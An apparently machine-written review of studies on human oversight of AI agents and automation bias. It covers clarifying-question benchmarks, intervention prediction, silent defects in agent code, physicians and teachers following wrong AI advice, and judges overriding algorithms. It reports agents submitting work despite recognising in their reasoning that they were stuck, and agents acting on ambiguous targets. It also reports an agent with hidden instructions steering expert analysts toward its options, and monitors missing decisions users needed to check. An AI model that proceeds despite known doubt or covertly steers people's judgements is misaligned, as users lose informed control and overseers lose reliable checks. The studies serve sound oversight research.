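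Coding agents can solve many more problems when they stop to ask for missing details. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten the descriptions of 500 software problems, leaving out details that the agent would need. Another language model played the user and answered questions from the full description. When agents were instructed that they must ask questions, they solved up to 74 per cent more problems than they did from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 per cent of its own.

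These gains come from forcing the agents to ask. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a random mix of full and shortened descriptions and let them decide whether to ask. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it failed to ask on 44 per cent of the shortened descriptions and asked needlessly on 8 per cent of the full ones. When they told it that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 18 and 3 per cent.

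The same encouragement did not work for every model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from failing to ask about 81 per cent of the shortened descriptions to failing on 10 per cent, but it also went from asking needless questions about none of the full descriptions to asking them about 36 per cent. Llama asked about nearly everything, including 93 per cent of the full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts. A company that adds "ask if unsure" to its instructions can't assume that the agent will pause in the right places.

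More questions did not necessarily bring more information. When forced to ask, Qwen 3 Coder averaged about six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they obtained almost the same amount of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. Qwen asked immediately, and sometimes searched for the files it had to change even after the user had named them. DeepSeek-V2's questions were often so technical that a user might not know the answer.

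Many gaps in a task's description appear only once the work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five gaps that exploration could not resolve. A database question might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11 per cent when it had only the task description. Approving a plan at the start would therefore have left most of these gaps open.

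The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when the model had to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Software, all information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
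| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These drops are larger than one would expect in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only 13 per cent of attempts. Still, the models often lacked the judgement to ask, even though they clearly had the skill to do most of the tasks.

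The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and went ahead on wrong beliefs. Claude often did notice, but in 45 per cent of the cases the researchers classed as alignment failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A pause that depends on the agent's doubt therefore works only if the agent both has that doubt and acts on it.

Trinh and colleagues penalise needless questions through a score called Ask-F1, which combines recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that resolved four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would score only 14.5 per cent, because its recall would be 80 per cent but its precision 8 per cent. Claude's precision was 54 per cent on the database tasks and 26 per cent on the software tasks. These figures may be too harsh, because a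 sensible question about something outside the list of planted gaps also counted as irrelevant. The score does not measure how much of the person's time the questions take, and the right balance between asking and guessing depends on how long an answer takes and how much harm a wrong guess does.

Training can improve a model's judgement about when to pause. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for each question that addressed a real gap and deducted a third as much for each irrelevant or repeated one. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more problems on new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped it with software tasks.

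The models in the table date from early 2026, but work from October suggests that the problem remains. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that necessary questions often go unasked when the model decides whether to ask, including under Ask-or-Assume (Edwards and Schuster, 2026). *CONTRA* instead has the agent search widely for possible questions and then filter out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this approach balanced recall and precision better than the other methods compared on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

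Agents don't reliably become more cautious when more is at stake. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of widely used coding agents by giving them unclear instructions for running computer systems. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous, and cues about how much damage a mistake could do had only a weak effect. This is a good reason to keep a fixed checkpoint before a destructive action, even if the agent can ask questions.

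### Predicting when a person would step in

A person watching an agent may want to stop it at a point where the agent would not pause to ask a question. Guo and colleagues tried to predict these moments using CowCorpus, their dataset of 400 recorded web sessions, which contains 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human actions. Half of the tasks were standard ones that every participant did, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest.

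Participants intervened over preferences and awkward pages as well as errors, and some intervened far more often than others. Guo and colleagues identified four styles: "hands-off" users almost never intervened, "hands-on" users intervened often and took many steps themselves, "collaborative" users made brief corrections and gave control back, and "takeover" users stepped in late and tended to keep control. A pause that suits a collaborative user might only annoy a hands-off one.

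The prediction task is to decide, before each action by the agent, whether the person will intervene. The predictor sees the history so far, the current web page and the action that the agent proposes. The test set had 251 steps, and people intervened at 37 of them. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Predictor | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms, in 214 other steps | Accuracy |
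|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B trained on the sessions | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. These figures are percentage points, and they look large mainly because the untrained models did so badly. Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step. After training, it was exactly as accurate as a rule that never predicts one, but more useful, because half of its 16 predictions of an intervention were right. It still missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Gemini caught more than half, but raised three or four false alarms for each one it caught.

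A separate score rewards alarms at the exact step and penalises early ones more the further off they are. The trained Gemma scored 0.303 on a scale from 0 to 1, just above Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.293. Guo and colleagues also trained separate versions for three of the user styles, leaving out the hands-off users, who gave them nothing to predict. Each version generally worked best for its own group, but the version trained on hands-on users worked better for takeover users than their own version did, probably because the takeover data contained only 11 steps with an intervention.

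People liked an agent that used these predictions, even though the predictions were weak. Guo and colleagues built the predictor into a browser agent that prompted the user only when the predictor indicated that the user was likely to intervene. Sixteen people, four of them from the original group, rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Their average rating for whether they had finished faster than they would have alone was 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.05 for the earlier agent. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two agents. The ratings also measure satisfaction rather than whether the tasks were done correctly, and users could be happier with fewer prompts even if more errors got through.

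A deeper problem with learning from past interventions is that people step in when they notice something, so a predictor trained on their behaviour learns to overlook the same errors they did. If nobody in the accounts department ever spotted duplicate payments, the records would contain no pauses at them.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by testing AI monitors that pick out the agent's decisions for a person to verify. One set of 100 cases comes from real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something, such as a clean-up step that risked deleting saved data. The monitor is given only what happened before the objection. Like CowCorpus, this set depends on what users noticed.

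For another set, the researchers altered five documented behaviours in each program and confirmed that the existing tests still passed. In one example, they replaced an exact-match measure with a looser one, which changed the meaning of an evaluation score. These defects are silent, and the right answer is known whether or not any user would have complained.

Sun and colleagues found that monitors usually did better on both sets of cases when software first grouped the scattered evidence by activity and linked it to its source. But on the cases from real sessions, the best of eight models scored only 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision the user needed to check.

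## Why people let wrong work through

A well-timed pause helps only if the person then finds what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied where that search fails. They asked 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, to build small features with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two. In the other two it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

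One participant recorded no activity on a final task, which left 71 silent-defect tasks to analyse. People found and fixed the defect in 28 of them (39 per cent).

### The stages of a catch

In one task, the agent had to write code that totals a member's account. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't affect it. The agent's code ignored refunds, treating them as cancelled charges.

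Say a member has an approved charge of £60. To catch the defect by testing, the programmer has to get through five stages:

1. She does some checking of her own after the supplied checks pass.
2. She tests something that the requirements of this task put at risk. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" its code, is too general.
3. Her test produces evidence of the defect. Adding a cancelled charge of £25 is a sensible test, but correct and faulty code both return £60. Adding a refund of £60 exposes the defect, because the total should be zero and the faulty code still returns £60.
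4. She realises that £60 is wrong.
5. She corrects the refund rule and tests the code again.

The table shows how many of the tasks with a silent defect reached each stage. Participants did three tasks in each round, one of which had a silent defect, and saw their first-round results before starting the second round.

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
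|---|---|---|---|
| Some extra checking | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| A relevant check | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Defect recognised | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Defect fixed | 9 | 17 | 26 |

The other two fixes came outside this sequence, at least one of them from reading the code directly.

Of the 43 misses, six came from people who relied only on the supplied checks, and 23 from people whose own checks were too general. In five, people tested a plausible risk that was not the real one. In another five, they misread output that revealed the defect, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

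People did some extra checking in 92 per cent of the tasks, so laziness is a poor explanation for most of the misses. In 29 of the 43 misses, they never tested any case where the requirements made failure a risk. One participant ran the test cases and the supplied checks, "and when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed case, and saw the code fail.

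People were much more likely to miss defects that were hard to see. Nine of 12 people caught the refund error, but only one of 12 caught an error in a timetable task. The timetable code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. Only a test in which one class ended exactly when the next began would have exposed the error. The overall figure of 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Beginner programmers caught 17 per cent of defects, while advanced programmers caught 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

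People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they were sure would therefore have revealed little. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful, but only if each person's rating was compared with their usual one. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

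They also spent longer on the defects they caught, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8, though they must have spent some of the extra time on repairs. A larger share of that time passed without typing (62 per cent, compared with 43), but a reviewer who is reading and thinking can look idle in an activity log.

The catch rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. People did extra checks about as often as before, but those checks turned up revealing evidence more often. People were also better at recognising what the evidence showed. Four of the 15 who had it in the first round missed the defect, compared with one of 20 in the second. One participant explained that failing a task they had expected to pass "made me think there might be a trap". Few reviewers in ordinary work get this kind of feedback, with a marked answer sheet after every third task. Practice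 may also explain part of the gain.

A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Overall, people caught about 40 per cent of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the visible failure.

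### Watching, searching and weighing the evidence

The idea that a good machine can make people worse at catching its errors comes from aviation. In a flight-simulator experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students with an automated aid were more likely than students without one to miss events the aid had not flagged. Students with the aid also followed its wrong prompts when reliable instruments contradicted it. Because the aid was usually right, their total score could still rise.

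*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked these effects with complacency and treated attention as central to both.

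People let wrong work through for several reasons, and any one of them can be enough on its own. The simplest is that they don't watch the AI closely as it works. If the accountant is answering email while the agent matches invoices, she doesn't see the step where it goes wrong. One of the 12 regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked.

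An accountant who watches the whole run may still check too little, for example only the invoices that the agent flagged. The 23 misses in which people made only general checks look like this kind of failure. People did check the work, but they stopped once they saw a sign of success.

She may also find the evidence and discount it, perhaps by deciding that the purchase order shows a lower amount because it leaves out delivery. In that case, more searching would not help her. The five programmers who produced output that revealed the error but did not understand it failed at the same point, although some of them may have misunderstood the requirement.

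Checking less is sometimes sensible. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked more when the stakes were high and less when an agent had done well before, and one participant in the main experiment said that its tasks "felt low stakes". The US health-research agency AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce clinicians' mental workload, but that clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. Checking less becomes a problem when a case needs careful review, and such cases are hard to identify when the output looks plausible.

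### Wrong advice to physicians

Physicians have years of training in the judgement they are checking, unlike volunteers given a short Python exercise, but they still follow a good deal of wrong advice.

The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

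| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestion | Correct ratings with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the evidence in front of them in the image, but a wrong suggestion still changed how most of them rated it. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. These drops in accuracy overstate the harm compared with working alone, because right suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column.

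Language models can present wrong advice as a fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had put errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the recommendations, but about 70 per cent of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

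Blinded reviewers scored each physician's reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

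This is good evidence that the quality of the advice matters and that a course in AI literacy does not remove the danger. It doesn't show that physicians would do better without the model, because the trial had no group working without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which all 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, which gave wrong advice in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. Physicians may therefore let wrong advice through partly because they don't know which advice to doubt, though the trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues.

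Physicians can also fail to notice that a tool has got worse. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine in November. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six of them (12.5 per cent) said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly.

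The physicians often overruled the AI. In the last block, when it was always wrong, they rejected its suggestion in more than half of the cases. At the start, when the AI was 90 per cent reliable, the physicians averaged 81 per cent and would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. They trusted it too little at the start and too much at the end, which fits with how few of them noticed the change in its reliability.

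The last block is harder to interpret because the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the visual display, which may have made the task more difficult. Neely adds that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. A group that had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, a type of cognitive forcing, did no better overall.

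Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which misleading but plausible explanations lowered medical students' diagnostic accuracy. Like the programmers who missed silent defects, the students tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

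### When errors are rare

Errors were common in these experiments. Twelve of the last 40 mammogram suggestions were wrong, the advice was wrong in half of the written cases, and two thirds of the coding agent's first attempts contained a defect. An agent in daily use at a company may be wrong in 1% of cases or less. *Flow-by-Flow* noted that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and there is reason to expect this even of careful reviewers.

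Suppose an odd-looking date appears on 90 per cent of the invoices the agent has matched wrongly and on 5 per cent of those it has matched correctly. If half of all matches are wrong, a match with an odd date is wrong 95 per cent of the time. If one match in 100 is wrong, a match with an odd date is wrong only 15 per cent of the time, because most odd dates come from the large number of correct matches.

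Odd dates are the same clue in both cases, but the accountant with the better agent learns from experience that they are usually harmless. If she stops following them up, she ignores a clue that accompanies nine in ten of the agent's errors. This might be a mistake even though she is right about the dates. If a missed error costs £500, a 15 per cent chance of one justifies spending up to £75 on checking. She would still find nothing wrong about 85 per cent of the time, which is discouraging.

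A trial with many planted errors may therefore overstate how many errors the same people would catch when errors are rare. In the programmers' second round, for example, participants had just received their results, and at least one was looking for a trap. But frequent errors don't always make people suspicious. In the heart-sound study, most of the physicians failed to report that their AI was getting worse.

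People using familiar tools in ordinary practice can also do better than the mammogram experiment suggests. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of electrocardiograms on which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in only a quarter of cases. Even so, 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. When errors are rare, people probably catch a smaller share of them, but the size of this effect for AI agents is uncertain.

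### Judgement calls with no right answer

An accountant can catch a misread amount by checking the invoice, but she has no such check for whether to book a disputed charge this month or wait for the supplier's reply when company policy permits both. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about such work, that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions.

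*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption. Fifty professional analysts, all experienced in estimating cause and effect from data, worked with the coding agent Claude Code for about an hour. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent.

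The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options:

- They could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs.
- They could compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed over the same period, or compare the farms' productivity levels directly with statistical adjustments.
- They could estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the whole membership.
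- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation, and the analysts did not know this. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

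The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgements towards it. In 39 per cent of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

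The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation (17 percentage points, not statistically significant). But the four earlier choices could largely determine that recommendation before the analyst reached it. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

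Few of the analysts acknowledged the agent's influence. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. About half regarded the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The figure of 15 per cent leaves open whether the other 85 per cent were aware of the agent's influence. People who have to justify a choice normally give reasons for it, and an analyst whom the agent had persuaded could sincerely give the agent's reasons. However, The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar, older experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Experienced estate agents followed the altered prices as closely as students did, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely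 denied it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

#### Analysts who worked without the agent

Analysts who used the agent also produced sounder work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

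Only 11 people worked without the agent, so the 55 per cent represents about six analyses. They also seem to have chosen not to use it, judging by another article on the same site, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). People who turn down an AI agent may differ in skill or habits from those who accept one, so the comparison is much weaker than the coin flips. The gap is still large enough that avoiding the agent looks like bad advice, though using it might help an analyst calculate correctly while leaving her with less control over what she calculates.

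Randomising by coin flip gives strong evidence that the agent changed people's choices in this setting. The evidence is weaker on how much an ordinary agent would do so, because Anthropic's researchers had told this one to argue for one side. The study used only one task, with artificial data about a fictional cooperative. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

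An agent without such instructions still favours some options. Cornelißen reports that the agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

#### Whether following the agent is an error

An analyst who took the agent's side did not let wrong work through in the sense that applies to a missed refund, because both options were defensible. For the same reason, an analyst who refused would not have corrected an error. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance normally assumes a right answer. A catch rate can't be measured without one.

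Going along with the agent can also be reasonable. An analyst who has no view on how to weight farms still has to choose, and people often take a competent colleague's suggestion in that situation. Choices made without an agent are not neutral either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams of social scientists used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' own beliefs about the question were a major reason their results differed. When instructions gave two AI coding agents an anti-immigration belief, the agents' average estimates barely moved. For a single study, an agent's stable default could be better than a choice shaped by the analyst's politics.

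The case weakens when the options lead to different decisions. At the cooperative, each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 per cent. An analyst may not be wrong to pick one option, but the board needs to know if the other would have reversed the recommendation, and an analyst who never considered it can't tell them. That omission is a fault in the analysis whether the first suggestion came from an AI agent, a textbook or a manager.

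Following the agent also reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose ten teams analyse the cooperative's data and, without AI, each is equally likely to choose either measure of productivity. The chance that all ten choose the same one is about 0.2 per cent. If all ten use an agent with the same preference and each follows it 86 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 22 per cent. A reader who assumed that the teams had decided independently would put far too much weight on their agreement.

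How closely the accountant needs to review the disputed charge depends on why the company wants her approval. If it only needs one permissible treatment, she can accept the agent's suggestion without harm. If her signature is supposed to show that a second person considered the question, she has to know how the other treatment would change the accounts and why someone might prefer it. She would approve the ledger in either case if she looked only for errors.

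## When people change work that was right

A reviewer can make correct entries wrong, and can also notice a wrong figure but replace it with another wrong one. The catch rate counts every error as either corrected or missed. That suits an error such as code that ignores refunds, but a reviewer may move an estimate, a price or a grade only part of the way towards the right value.

### Corrections that fall short

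Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, measured how far experts move a wrong score. In a preregistered experiment, they asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to regrade a piece of student work. Each teacher saw an exercise from their own subject, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and an earlier score of 5 out of 10. That score was always wrong, because either four answers were correct, which made the fair grade 8, or only one was, which made it 2. The researchers randomized which version each teacher saw and whether the earlier score was described as a colleague's or an AI system's.

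The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade, on average. The score they started from was 3 points away.

| Score of 5 out of 10 | Fair grade | Remaining error, "human" label | Remaining error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

On average, teachers removed about half of the error when a score was too harsh and less than half when it was too lenient, although they could work out the right score from the list in front of them. The averages don't show whether most teachers made partial corrections or some corrected the score fully while others left it alone.

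When the score was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place under the AI label than under the human label. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, after adjusting for differences between teachers. (The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent.) When the score was too lenient, the label had no clear effect.

Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. A statistical analysis in the paper supports this, attributing more than half of the label's effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability and responsibility. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also gave these ratings after they had graded. It does seem clear that a low opinion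 of AI did not protect them, and Megalokonomou said in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant."

The extra deference to a harsh AI score appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, though some of the differences between groups are too uncertain to rely on. The setting was also artificial, since each teacher graded one exercise, no real student's mark depended on it, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers might take more care with their own pupils, but they would rarely have a list of which answers were right.

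The label's effect is small compared with the error that remained under either label, though the effect has received most of the attention. Lenient scores ended up furthest from the fair grade, and teachers treated them about the same whoever had given them. Many teachers may be reluctant to give anyone a 2.

### Overruling a sound recommendation

That experiment could not show how often people change a correct score, because every score in it was wrong. The best field evidence comes from employers and courts that used older prediction tools. These tools only calculate a score from records or a questionnaire, so their accuracy has little bearing on today's agents, but they are still useful for studying how people decide to overrule a machine.

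Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the test but let them hire whomever they preferred. Half of the workers left within 99 days, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. The test was useful by that measure, because workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25 per cent longer.

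Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each applicant a manager passed over for someone with a lower rating. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible in the same pool of applicants. Suppose three applicants rated green, one rated yellow and one rated red apply for one job. A manager who hires the yellow applicant passes over three better-rated people. Hiring the red applicant would have meant passing over four, so the exception rate is 75 per cent. The average rate across nearly 3,700 pools was 22 per cent.

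Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. If managers had overruled it only when they knew something it had missed, those with more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. At the firms that measured output, there was no sign that managers with more exceptions were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

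The records show who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks the same as one who ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

Bail decisions allow a stronger test, because chance largely determines which judge hears which case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

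A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she is excellent at assessing risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been had the court released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by extrapolating from the misconduct seen under more lenient judges, who had a similar mix of cases and released nearly everyone with such scores.

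At the same release rates, the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

These figures assume that judges should care only about misconduct, which is close to what the law in that city required. The conditions were also poor for human judgement. Judges usually made their decision from a written report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges rarely asked the defendant anything. A judge who had questioned the defendant at length might have had better reasons to disagree with the score.

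*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports on a retailer of car replacement parts that let its merchants override the recommendations of a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

In all three studies, the overrides taken together did more harm than good, even though most of the people making them were experienced and had information that the tool lacked. The studies can't show whether a particular override was a mistake; a red applicant, for example, may have been the best hire of the year.

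### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled a faulty tool much better. They take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether to investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the case. Because of a software fault, some scores were based on wrong information, often a zero where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the workers' decisions with both the original scores and recalculated ones.

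The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. The results of the investigations tended to support their decisions. Among the investigated families in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others.

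Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the system marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and still investigated 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted inflated scores below the highest range.

The workers were giving the tool's score some weight. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71 per cent of the cases that deserved the highest marking, up from 58 per cent before. Their behaviour therefore can't be explained simply as algorithm aversion, in which people stop following a system after seeing it make mistakes.

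De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good result. The workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may have reached a different view from better information without ever noticing that a score was wrong. The study can't separate these explanations because it looks back at decisions already made. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and the right ones were themselves scores from the same model, not measures of the child's actual situation.

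### When an override helps

The call workers had information that the tool lacked. The bail judges also had information that their algorithm lacked, but most of them made worse decisions than it did. Good and bad judges differed in how they used that information.

Good and bad judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar. To see what else was influencing them, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The good judges did better than the model of their own behaviour, which suggests that they were using other relevant information. The bad judges did worse than the model of theirs, mostly adding noise when they departed from their usual pattern.

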